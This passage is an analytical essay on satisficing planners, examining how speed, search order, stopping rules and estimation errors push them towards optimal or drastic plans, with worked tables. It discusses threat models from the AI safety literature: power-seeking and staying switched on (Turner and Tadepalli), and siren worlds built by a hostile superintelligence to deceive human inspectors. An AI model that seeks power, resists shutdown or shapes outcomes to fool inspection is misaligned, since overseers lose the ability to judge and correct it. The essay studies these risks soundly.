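| 100 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
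| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Each time the batch grows tenfold, the gap between the top plan and a perfect score shrinks by a factor of about ten. The single line of the program that picks from the list of acceptable plans therefore determines whether more computing power affects quality.

The difference is much larger when the tail is heavy. With a threshold of 2 and a batch of 1,000, taking the top plan instead of a random acceptable one raises the mean from 2.37 to 3.24 under the normal distribution and from 4 to 56 under the Pareto distribution.

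### When better proposals mean better plans

So far the proposal distribution has stayed the same while the planner got faster. But a planner that learns from experience will usually propose good plans more often, which can raise the quality of the first acceptable plan even if the planner never compares plans.

Let the probability of proposing a plan with utility *u* be proportional to *e*^(*cu*). A larger *c* gives more weight to high-utility plans, and setting *c* to 0 gives the uniform distribution again.

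| *c* | Chance that a proposal reaches 0.9 | Mean accepted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.950 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.958 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.981 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.990 |

At *c* = 50, the planner accepts its first proposal more than 99% of the time. The threshold has almost no effect, because the plans it tends to propose are already well above it. This seems to be the most realistic way for a satisficer to drift towards the optimum, because it requires neither a strange first proposal nor a decision to become a maximiser.

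But better proposals don't have to raise the mean score of the acceptable plans. Suppose training teaches a planner only to avoid unacceptable plans, so that its proposals are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. All of them pass, but the mean is still 0.95. If training instead teaches the planner the easiest ways to pass, and its proposals cluster between 0.9 and 0.92, the mean falls to 0.91. The effect depends on whether the planner learns to prefer better acceptable plans to worse ones. Rewarding the planner for its exact score encourages that preference, while giving every passing plan the same reward does not, at least not directly.

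Raw speed has the same effect if the planner generates each proposal by internally drawing 1,000 plans and selecting the best, since its first proposal will then average 0.999. From outside, the planner looks like a satisficer that accepted its first proposal, but it acted as a maximiser when it generated that proposal.

Other searches make each proposal by changing the last one. A program that draws up a rota might start with a bad one and keep making small improvements. If each change adds between 0 and 0.02 to the rota's utility, with every amount in that range equally likely, the program will overshoot a threshold of 0.9 by an average of less than 0.007. It will finish at about 0.907, far below the 0.95 that independent draws would give. A satisficer that improves its plan in small steps has very little surplus, however quickly it takes them, and would need bigger steps to get more.

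### Searches that follow an order

Many planners work through candidates in some order instead of drawing them at random. The most reassuring order is least effort first, which Vaniver's well-behaved satisficer roughly follows. Vaniver pointed out that such a planner is solving two problems at once, reaching the threshold and minimizing effort and harm among the plans that reach it. Vaniver thought that solving the second problem exactly would take too much computation, so the order should only *generally* run from low effort to high.

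When a planner considers plans from shortest to longest, greater capability can have the opposite effect to the one Bostrom feared. If each hour of work on a task halves the remaining chance of failure, a planner that lengthens its plans in steps of a minute will first reach a 95% chance of success with a plan that takes 4 hours and 20 minutes. If a more capable planner can cut the chance of failure tenfold with each hour, it will accept a plan that takes 1 hour and 19 minutes. The more capable planner does less work, and its plan is hardly any closer to the maximum, since both plans barely exceed 95%.

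This relies on drastic plans taking more effort than modest ones. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* called that a tacit assumption, and noted that there may be little difference, to a satisficer, between "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans". The second plan is far more work for a weak planner, but the extra work might be tiny for a very powerful one, and a drastic shortcut might even be easier. So trying the least-effort plans first may protect less as planners grow more capable, unless the measure of effort also counts harm. Armstrong suggested testing for this by giving the AI imaginary destructive powers that take no effort to use, and checking whether it uses them.

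A planner might also consider plans with the shortest descriptions first. "Do whatever is best" would come up early, but so would many other plans that leave things out. In a common version of this idea, a plan's probability halves with every extra bit in its description. If a list of precautions adds 100 bits, about a dozen letters of plain text, the careful version of a plan is roughly 10³⁰ times less likely than the careless one. Unnecessary detail makes a drastic plan less likely too, so a preference for short descriptions favours careless plans but not elaborate conquests.

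*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes a much stronger claim. It considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer). According to the essay, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone.

This may well be right for goals that hard. A short text can't contain the full design for such an invention, so most short plans that succeed would have to start another powerful process to work it out. But the plans' success doesn't by itself show that most of them are lethal. The draw would usually produce a lethal plan only if such plans had more short, successful variations than harmless ones, and someone would have to show this for the task in question. For painting a car, it seems very unlikely.

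A planner is most likely to produce near-optimal plans if it searches best first, making a rough estimate of every plan's utility and then checking plans properly, starting with the most promising. Perfect estimates would lead it to accept the best plan immediately, whatever the threshold, while worthless ones would be no better than drawing plans at random. In general, the better the estimates, the further the accepted plan tends to exceed the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 plans whose utilities follow a standard normal distribution, and the threshold is 2. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the real utilities, the first plan checked has a mean utility of 1.62, so the planner will often reject it. With a correlation of 0.9, the mean is 2.92, well above the mean of 2.37 for plans drawn at random from those that meet the threshold. A more capable planner is largely one that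 makes better estimates, so a satisficer that searches best first will probably choose plans closer to the optimum as it becomes more capable.

### A high score is not the same as extreme means

People who worry about satisficers mostly worry about how a plan affects the rest of the world, which is a separate question from how high it scores. For example, a plan to paint one car and then guard it with an army may score only slightly better than a plan to just paint it.

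Suppose one plan in 1,000 is drastic and the rest are modest. The utilities of modest plans follow a standard normal distribution. Those of drastic plans are also normal with a mean of 0, but have twice the standard deviation, since drastic plans can go very well or very badly for the planner's goal. The planner draws plans at random and accepts the first one whose utility reaches the threshold.

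| Threshold | Chance that the accepted plan is drastic |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 6 | 99.9% |

At a threshold of 6, the planner almost always does something drastic, because modest plans hardly ever reach that utility. It does so without trying to maximise anything, and the plans it accepts have a mean utility of only about 6.6. Speed doesn't affect these percentages, but it does affect whether anyone would set the planner such a task, since the search takes about 740,000 draws on average and a slow planner might never finish.

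In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) had earlier used a similar contrast to argue *for* satisficing. He imagined people inspecting detailed descriptions of possible futures and choosing one to bring about. A few would be what he called siren worlds, which look irresistible but conceal terrible suffering. Others would be marketing worlds, in which nothing is deliberately hidden but everything serves to impress the inspector. Because a truly good world is not shaped solely to look good, he expected both kinds to score higher on inspection. A search for the highest-scoring world would therefore find a deceptive one.

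According to Armstrong, a random choice among acceptable worlds would probably turn out well because ordinary acceptable worlds far outnumber deceptive ones. He also considered taking the best of a limited sample. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no deceptive ones, but no good ones either, and he guessed that a search would need to cover at least a trillion to find anything good. Searching more worlds turns up better ones but also increases the danger of a deceptive one.

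Suppose that roughly one world in 10¹² is acceptable and one in 10¹⁵ is deceptive, and that a deceptive world always gets the top score if the search includes one.

| Worlds searched | Chance of including an acceptable world | Chance that the top-scoring world is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | one in a billion | one in a trillion |
| 10¹² | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10¹³ | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 10¹⁵ | nearly 100% | 63% |
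| 10¹⁶ | nearly 100% | over 99.99% |

A planner that always takes the top world has a fairly narrow range of search sizes that are big enough to succeed and small enough to be safe. A hundredfold increase in speed could take it from too small a search to an unsafe one. A commenter called Lumifer proposed stopping at the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With these numbers, the first acceptable world is deceptive 0.1% of the time, whatever the planner's speed.

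This advantage depends on drawing the worlds at random. Armstrong's post begins with a hostile superintelligence that designs every world it offers for inspection. If all those worlds are deceptive, so is the first acceptable one. His other suggestion, restricting the search to the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions, has the same weakness. It leaves only about 33 million futures, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance, but he requires that none of the decisions switch on an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection.

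Ordinary scoring errors have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose real utilities and the errors in the planner's estimates are both standard normal. A satisficer that accepts the first estimate above 2 overrates its plan by 1.32 on average. A planner that takes the highest of 1,000 estimates overrates its plan by 2.29 on average, and with a million plans by about 3.4. In this model, the average real utility of the chosen plan also rises, so the larger search still helps. Siren worlds are dangerous because the errors in their scores are far larger than the differences between non-deceptive plans.

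### Why satisficers might seek power

There is also a mathematical argument that satisficers will tend towards extreme means, and it doesn't depend on high scores. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from the observation that a planner with more power can bring about more outcomes. If many different outcomes might be the one that suits the planner, most of them will probably require it to get power first, or at least to stay switched on.

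They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximiser survives in the four where eating one of the fruits has utility 10.

An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* repeats the count for a satisficer with a threshold of 3, which picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. Applied to Pac-Man, it gives:

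| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Maximiser survives? | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | No | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | No | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 100% |

The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and in two cases it is certain to survive. Averaged over the six cases, both planners survive two-thirds of the time, though the satisficer's mean utility is 7.5, a quarter less than the maximiser's 10. A planner that ignored utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

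The general theorem applies to decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect the rule from one set of outcomes to another. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. Suppose each assignment of utilities that makes the planner favour *A* can be reshuffled in *n* ways that make it favour *B*, with no reshuffled version counted twice. Then at least *n* times as many assignments favour *B* as favour *A*. For the Pac-Man maximiser, *n* is 2. If survival led to a million outcomes and death still led to only one, *n* would be a million.

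The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, whether it selects the highest, the lowest or anything above a threshold.

Capability matters because a more capable algorithm can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare learning algorithms on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward will make it collect a sword from another one. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more widely, so developers can direct it to many more places, nearly all of which require it to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and will seek power under most of the goals they might be given.

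This applies to a satisficer only if it chooses among *outcomes*. One that chose its individual moves at random would soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving, where turning the steering wheel at random is quite different from driving to a random destination. A weak planner whose proposals are little more than random moves will rarely do anything that needs power. A strong planner that can propose "end up with the apple" and then work out how to do it is much more like the satisficer in the table.

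### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who has randomly chosen desires. Sia is a maximiser, but much of the argument carries over to a planner asked only for a good plan. If she is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, then in a one-off decision she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. Gallow does find some biases when there are more options or several stages. One of them, towards choices that allow more choices later, supports Turner and Tadepalli.

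In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, the best one comes after the first day nine times out of ten, so she will wait on the first day that often.

But Gallow argues that this bias is weaker than it sounds. Sia may be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. Similarly, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will rarely say either. A preference for further choices is also different from an instinct for survival. If a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, a Sia with random desires will tend to play the round. A world without people might also give her fewer decisions to make, since other agents force decisions on her.

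In the prize game, too, a satisficer's choice depends heavily on how it searches. Suppose half of all prizes are good enough. A satisficer that looks at all ten and picks an acceptable one at random will wait on the first day about nine times in ten, as Sia does. One that considers the prizes in the order they arrive will take the first prize half the time and wait past the third day only one time in eight.

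Another problem is how to count outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises an earlier theorem about maximisers by Turner and other colleagues, which relies on the same kind of counting. In that theorem's main example, shutting down is a single state, while staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are much alike and treat them as one, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what such an agent would do.

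This is a serious objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. Rank has a similar problem as a measure of near-optimality, since listing the same plan ten times changes its neighbours' positions. Still, Dreamland doesn't make the theorem false, and the theorem may be informative when the extra outcomes differ in ways that matter to the planner's goal.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it from reshuffled versions of those values. If Pac-Man's designers have given death a utility of 0, it doesn't matter what he would do under the other four assignments. The usual reply is that designers often don't know which outcomes their utility function favours, so they should treat the real function as one of many they might have written by accident. That is a fair reason for caution, but designers don't write utility functions by shuffling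 numbers among outcomes, and Thorstad finds it hard to assess how easily an agent could have ended up with one of the reshuffled versions.

For satisficers, a simpler reply is that the order in which they consider outcomes can reverse the tendency to survive or make it absolute. The Pac-Man satisficer picks at random among acceptable outcomes, but it could instead consider them in a fixed order and accept the first with a utility of at least 3. If the order is death, cherry, apple, it dies in the four cases where death scores 5 or 10 and survives in only two. If it considers death last, it survives in all six. The order matters because a rule that follows it no longer depends only on utilities. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this, since their theorem doesn't apply to rules that aren't retargetable, and they give the example of a stubborn rule that always makes the same choice.

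A planner could therefore explicitly test its acceptable plans for safety, for instance by estimating how much power each would give it and preferring those that give it less. An imperfect test can help, but it has to be more accurate where drastic plans are more common. If ten in eleven acceptable plans are drastic and a filter removes 90% of the drastic ones, a plan chosen at random from the rest still has an even chance of being drastic. Removing 99% reduces that chance to one in eleven.

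## When is it worth searching for a better plan?

So far, somebody has picked the threshold. A planner can also calculate it by estimating whether considering one more plan would be worth the effort. Economists have studied this calculation since the 1960s, mostly for people looking for bargains and jobs. The resulting threshold rises as search takes less effort. A planner that uses it will therefore get closer to the optimum as it gets faster, even if it draws its plans at random and none of them involves building a maximiser.

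### Putting a price on each extra plan

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) imagined a market where half the sellers ask $2 for an item and the other half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. Visiting a second seller lowers the expected price by 25 cents, a third by another 12.5 cents and a fourth by about 6 cents. The buyer should stop when another visit would cost more than it is expected to save. If a visit takes 10 cents' worth of time, the buyer should visit three sellers.

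But a buyer who decides in advance to visit three sellers wastes two visits whenever the first seller asks $2. *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) models a worker who decides after each offer whether to look for another. The worker's best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a critical value, which economists now call the reservation value.

The same reasoning applies to a planner. Suppose the best plan it has found has utility *r*, and considering another plan would cost *c*, measured in the same units as utility. If the new plan has a lower utility than *r*, the planner keeps the old one and gains nothing. If the new plan's utility *u* is higher, the planner gains *u* − *r*. One more step of search is worth exactly what it costs when:

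*c* = *E*[max(*u* − *r*, 0)]

The right-hand side shrinks as *r* rises, because a better plan is harder to improve on. Each cost therefore has a single reservation value, and the planner should stop as soon as it finds a plan with at least that value.

If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − *r*)²/2, so *r* = 1 − √(2*c*). The table compares a planner that uses this threshold with one whose threshold stays at 0.8.

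| Cost per plan | Reservation value | Plans considered, on average | Mean accepted utility | Mean with threshold fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

When the search penalty is 0.02 per plan, the two planners behave identically. As the penalty falls, the first planner approaches the maximum and the second does not change.

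McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, a survey of the theory, show that the reservation value also equals the expected value of the plan the planner accepts minus its expected search costs. In the first row, for example, the accepted plan is worth 0.9 on average and the search costs average 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which leaves 0.8. At a cost of 0.0002, the planner with the fixed threshold is left with 0.899 and the other with 0.98. A planner that cares only about its utility and its search costs therefore has a reason to give up a fixed threshold when search costs fall.

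The threshold rises more slowly here than it would if the planner kept searching for as long as before. When considering each plan takes a hundredth of the computation, the planner considers only ten times as many plans. If each plan also takes a hundredth of the time, the whole search takes a tenth as long as before.

### When utility has no ceiling

When utilities have a maximum of 1, the threshold *r* cannot rise above 1. Utilities that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 have no maximum. The chance that a plan exceeds *r* is *e*^(−*r*), and plans that exceed it do so by 1 on average, so the expected gain from another plan is also *e*^(−*r*). Setting this gain equal to *c*, the utility lost by generating another plan, gives *r* = ln(1/*c*). Each tenfold fall in *c* raises the threshold by about 2.3, however high it already is.

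Under the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution with an index of 2, a plan exceeds *r* with probability 1/*r*², and plans that exceed *r* do so by an average of *r*. The expected gain is therefore 1/*r*, and setting it equal to *c* gives a reservation value of 1/*c*.

| Cost per plan | Threshold, uniform | Threshold, exponential | Threshold, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
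| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

In the last two columns there is no best plan, so we can't measure how near the planner is to the optimum by difference or ratio. But we can still use rank. In the exponential case, the share of proposals that would beat the accepted plan averages *c*/2, so it shrinks as the cost falls and is one in 20,000 at the lowest cost in the table.

If the tail is so heavy that the average utility is infinite, another draw is always worth taking, so the planner never stops. McMillan and Rothschild mention an even more extreme case, in which the distribution has no finite moments and no optimal rule exists. A planner that expected its options to follow such a distribution would need some other reason to stop, such as a deadline.

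### Why long shots come first

These examples assume that all plans look alike until the planner examines them. In practice, a planner can often tell beforehand that some kinds of plan are riskier than others. Weitzman (1979) solved this version of the problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his model, Pandora has a set of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of rewards, and can keep only one reward. She should calculate a reservation value for each box, open the boxes from the highest value to the lowest, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

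This order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company is considering two research projects and can use the results of only one. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is also quicker. After allowing for the delay, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should try omega first, because it can expect 56.3 that way and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. It needn't pay for alpha if omega succeeds, and can still turn to it if omega fails.

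The chance of a very good outcome raises a box's reservation value, and bad outcomes don't count against it, because Pandora can throw away what she finds. This is worrying if drastic plans have more variable utilities than modest ones, as in the earlier example, where the standard deviations were 2 and 1. With a search cost of 0.01, the reservation value is 4.4 for a drastic plan and 1.9 for a modest one, so a planner that follows Weitzman's rule examines all the drastic plans before any modest one.

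Suppose that only ten of 10,000 plans are drastic. A planner that searches in an efficient order examines those ten first, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will reach 1.94, a more exact figure for the reservation value of a modest plan. If one does, the planner takes a drastic plan without examining any modest ones. A planner that drew plans at random with the same threshold would choose a drastic one only 0.6% of the time. The difference comes from the search order, since neither planner is designed to favor drastic plans.

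Lowering the search cost to 0.0001 helps in this example, because the planner then stops only when it finds a plan with a value of at least 3.36. The ten drastic plans include one that good only 38% of the time. Otherwise the planner goes on to the modest plans and almost always finds one that is good enough. This would not happen if the planner had endless drastic plans to examine.

Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't generalise easily. It assumes, for instance, that the boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others. It also assumes that examining a plan has no side effects. Simulating a drastic plan does no harm if the planner then rejects it, but trying the plan out might do harm.

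### Will the threshold rise with capability?

If a programmer sets a threshold of 0.8, making the planner faster won't change it. But the people who use the planner may raise it. Simon thought that people's standards adapt to what they can easily get, and a company that buys a faster scheduling program will probably ask it for better timetables.

Armstrong wanted to automate this habit, and a commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested rules that don't need a threshold set in advance. The planner could keep searching as long as doing so takes few resources, and stop when it hasn't found a better plan for a certain number of steps or when its rate of improvement drops too low.

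Two stopping rules that behave alike on the developers' own machine can produce different results on a faster one if one rule counts steps and the other counts time. If the planner stops after 100 candidates in a row have failed to beat its best plan, it will do equally well on a fast computer and a slow one. If it stops after a minute without improvement, then on a computer that is 100 times faster, 100 times as many candidates must fail before it stops, and it will usually end with a better plan.

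A planner may also learn while it searches. It might start with low expectations, find several excellent plans and conclude that it should keep searching for a better one. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain the best guide to searching and stopping under a large class of learning rules, although the values change with the searcher's beliefs.

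Thresholds also depend on what is at stake. Stigler pointed out that the gain from finding a lower price grows with the amount the buyer spends. Similarly, if a planner's task becomes ten times as important and examining a plan takes the same effort, the threshold changes as much as if that effort had fallen to a tenth. People will presumably give more important tasks to more capable planners, which would raise thresholds further.

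### A faster planner may have other things to do

Cheaper computing doesn't always make search cheaper, because the planner's time can become more valuable. Stigler observed that time is worth more to people with larger incomes, and McCall counted the alternatives a job seeker gives up among the costs of looking for a job. If a planner becomes 100 times faster, but each minute of its time also becomes 100 times more valuable, the cost of considering a plan doesn't change.

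To see when this might happen, consider a planner with an endless queue of similar jobs, which it does one at a time. Examining a plan takes time *τ*, carrying one out takes time *s*, and the highest average utility the planner can earn per hour is *λ*. Each hour spent on one job is an hour lost to the others, so examining another plan costs *λτ* and carrying one out costs *λs*. A plan is worth carrying out if its utility is at least *λs*. That is the threshold *r*, and the equation for it becomes:

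*λτ* = *E*[max(*u* − *r*, 0)]

If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *r* depends only on the ratio *k* = *τ*/*s* and equals 1 + *k* − √(*k*² + 2*k*).

| Time to examine a plan ÷ time to carry one out | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 |

If the planner becomes 100 times faster at both thinking and acting, the ratio stays the same and so does the threshold. If it only thinks faster, the threshold rises. This suggests that a planner that writes short programs might get much faster without becoming choosier, because it can start the next program sooner. A planner that paints cars should become much choosier, because the paint still takes just as long to dry.

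The argument assumes that the planner's time is scarce. If the planner is a program that its owner can copy onto a thousand machines, most of them may otherwise sit idle, so extra search would take almost no time away from other work. Other uses for the planner's time can hold the threshold down, but it would therefore be unwise to rely on them.

### When the estimates are wrong

More search also gains less than it seems to when the planner's estimates contain errors. Even if the estimates are right on average, the plan with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

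In the earlier example with standard normal utilities and errors, a planner that took the highest of 1,000 estimates overrated its plan by 2.29 on average. Because utilities and errors vary equally, the plan's real utility also averages 2.29, compared with 3.24 for a planner with perfect estimates. To average 3.24, the planner with errors would have to consider roughly 250,000 plans.

The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in their correction to the original paper. A plan that is much better than the rest is likely to rank first even without a lucky error in its estimated value.

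The remedy in the 2006 paper is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian statistics, which means moving it towards what the planner expected before it looked. In this example, the planner should halve every estimate. That doesn't change which plan comes top, but it does change how long the planner should search. If considering a plan costs 0.01, the best policies are:

| Planner | Stops when its raw estimate reaches | Plans considered, on average | Mean real utility |
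|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect estimates | 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 |
| Errors, corrected | 2.55 | 28 | 1.56 |
| Errors, taken at face value | 2.92 | 52 | 1.72 |

A planner that accounts for errors in its estimates searches less than one with perfect estimates, because each new plan provides less information. A planner that treats its estimates as exact searches nearly twice as long as it should. It gets a slightly better plan, but not enough to justify the extra search. McCall found something similar in the job market, where workers who overestimate the wages on offer stay unemployed for too long.

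Halving the estimates preserves the plans' ranking only because every plan's error has the same spread. Suppose an ordinary plan has an estimate of 2 and the usual error standard deviation of 1, while a strange plan has an estimate of 3 and an error standard deviation of 3. If the planner expected both to have a utility of 0 before estimating them, the adjusted estimates are 1 for the ordinary plan and 0.3 for the strange one. A planner that correctly accounts for how unreliable its estimates are will therefore often choose ordinary plans without being told to be cautious. A planner that wrongly treated the two estimates as equally reliable would choose the strange plan.

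Errors also make it harder to justify replacing a plan that already works well. Rasmusen (1992) argued that if valuations are noisy and a random innovation would usually make things worse, a company's manager should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than current practice. This threshold should be higher for more successful companies.

All these limits weaken as estimates improve. In the table, perfect estimates raise the mean real utility from 1.56 to 2.32 and make it worthwhile to consider more plans. Estimation errors can explain why today's planner stops well short of the optimum, but they aren't a reason to expect a better planner to stop there too.

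### Deciding how long to think

In computer science, metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives the example of a medical decision in which a computer's answer improves the longer it works, but the delay harms the patient. The computer should stop when another second of delay would harm the patient more than the improved answer would help.

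In one of their models, the value of the answer after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), where *k* is the speed at which it improves. If each second of delay subtracts *c* from that value, the ideal stopping time is ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the computer should work for 9.16 seconds. If *c* doubles to 0.08, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and the value after subtracting the loss from delay drops from 0.23 to 0.02.

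Horvitz and Breese varied the cost of delay. We can also keep the cost at 0.04 and make the computer faster:

| Speed, *k* | Ideal thinking time | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.16 seconds | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3.22 seconds | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.55 seconds | 0.996 |

The fastest computer searches for the shortest time and finds the plan closest to optimal, so a short search is not evidence of restraint. This assumes that plans improve smoothly with more computation. Some problems are so hard that even a much faster computer would get no closer to the best plan.

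A planner can also spend too long deciding how long to think, so Horvitz and Breese count the time this decision takes. In their example it takes a hundredth of a second, because the computer only has to put a few numbers into a formula.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the problem differently, with an idea called bounded optimality. They asked which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment, instead of asking a planner to make the best decision about every step of its own thinking. The designers can do the difficult comparison in advance, and the best program may be very simple.

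A satisficer with a fixed threshold can be bounded-optimal. In the first example, the rule "accept the first plan that reaches 0.8" was the best one available when each plan cost 0.02 to consider. On a machine that is 100 times cheaper to run, that rule is no longer the best, and designers who wanted bounded optimality would replace the program with one whose threshold is 0.98.

### Is satisficing just optimising with costs included?

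Some definitions of satisficing already account for the effort of searching. *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control* (Goodrich, Stirling and Frost, 1998) describes a satisficing search as one for the best solution that ends when further searching is no longer worthwhile. On that definition, an instrumental satisficer is an optimiser that takes the effort of searching into account. Few philosophers object to this kind of satisficing, but they disagree about whether anything else should be called satisficing.

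*We Are Optimizers* argues that apparent cases of settling for good enough turn out to be optimising once we count everything that matters to the chooser. One example comes from the philosopher Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera. She could have gone to Rome and been happier there despite the hassle, but she was content to stay. The paper supposes that she had seven days left, that a day in Rome was worth 12 units and a day on the Riviera 10, and that the journey would take one day and cost 2 units in hassle. Six days in Rome, minus the hassle, come to 70 units, the same as seven days on the Riviera. With one more unit of hassle, staying would be the best choice, and with one less, she would be settling for good enough. An observer who saw only that she stayed couldn't tell whether she was optimising or settling.

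In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker distinguishes satisficers from other choosers by what they aim for. Mary wants as much of something good as she can get, but accepts less because of a competing consideration, such as another person's rights. Suzy wants only a certain amount, for its own sake, and takes an option that provides it even when she knows a better one is available. Tucker counts only Suzy as a satisficer. He thinks that nearly all the existing defences of satisficing actually defend choosing as Mary does, but that the three main objections to choosing as Suzy does also fail, which leaves what he calls a kind of stalemate.

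In one of Tucker's examples, a genie offers someone any level of well-being they like, and for every level there is a higher one. No choice is the best, yet many philosophers think it is rational to pick some very high level and stop. Tucker doesn't count even this as a reason to aim for good enough for its own sake, because the chooser may still want as much well-being as possible. If each higher level took more effort to request, that would settle when to stop, but in this example it takes no extra effort.

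According to *We Are Optimizers*, Schmidtz and Michalos object that optimisers can never reach the true optimum, because people can always improve the instrumental considerations that tell them when to stop. The paper replies that this sets an impossible ideal, and that a decision can be the best one overall without being perfect in every respect. Horvitz and Breese took much the same attitude when they assigned a small fixed penalty to the decision about when to stop.

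At a search cost of 0.02 per plan, a planner like Suzy with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same choices as an instrumental satisficer. The two behave differently only when the search cost changes, so developers who want to know which one they have built would need to lower that cost and see whether the threshold changes.

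## How much harder is the best plan to find than a good one?

A planner that searches for longer as computing gets cheaper will approach the best plan only if the extra search keeps finding better ones. Extra search always did in the earlier examples, where the planner could draw complete plans at random and score each one. In practice, a plan usually has many parts, and every extra part multiplies the number of possible plans. A van with 20 deliveries can make them in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders, so no planner will find the best order by trying them all. It needs a method that uses the structure of the problem, and some problems allow much better methods than others.

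Finding the best plan can be NP-hard even when finding a good one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists think that NP-hard problems have no fast method. If the running time doubles with each added part, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time.

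### Packing a knapsack and setting switches

Suppose a hiker has 100 items, each with a weight and a value, and a knapsack with a weight limit. Finding the most valuable load is NP-hard, and there are about 10³⁰ possible loads. Yet the hiker can get as close to the best value as they like by rounding:

1. Choose a permitted error *ε*, such as 1% of the best load's value.
2. Multiply the value of the most valuable item by *ε*, divide by the number of items *n*, and call the result *K*. Round every item's value down to a multiple of *K*.
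3. Go through the items one at a time, keeping a table of the lightest load that reaches each possible total of rounded values.
4. Choose the highest total whose lightest load is within the limit.

Rounding lowers each item's value by less than *K*, so it lowers the value of any load by less than *nK*, which is *ε* times the value of the most valuable item. If every item fits in the knapsack by itself, the best load is worth at least as much as the most valuable item. The chosen load is therefore worth at least 1 − *ε* times as much as the best one. The method takes about *n*³/*ε* steps.

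| Permitted error | Steps for 100 items |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million |
| 1% | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 billion |

Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps, and an ordinary computer can do a billion simple steps in seconds. A planner that improves its accuracy whenever this takes little computation will therefore get very close to the best load.

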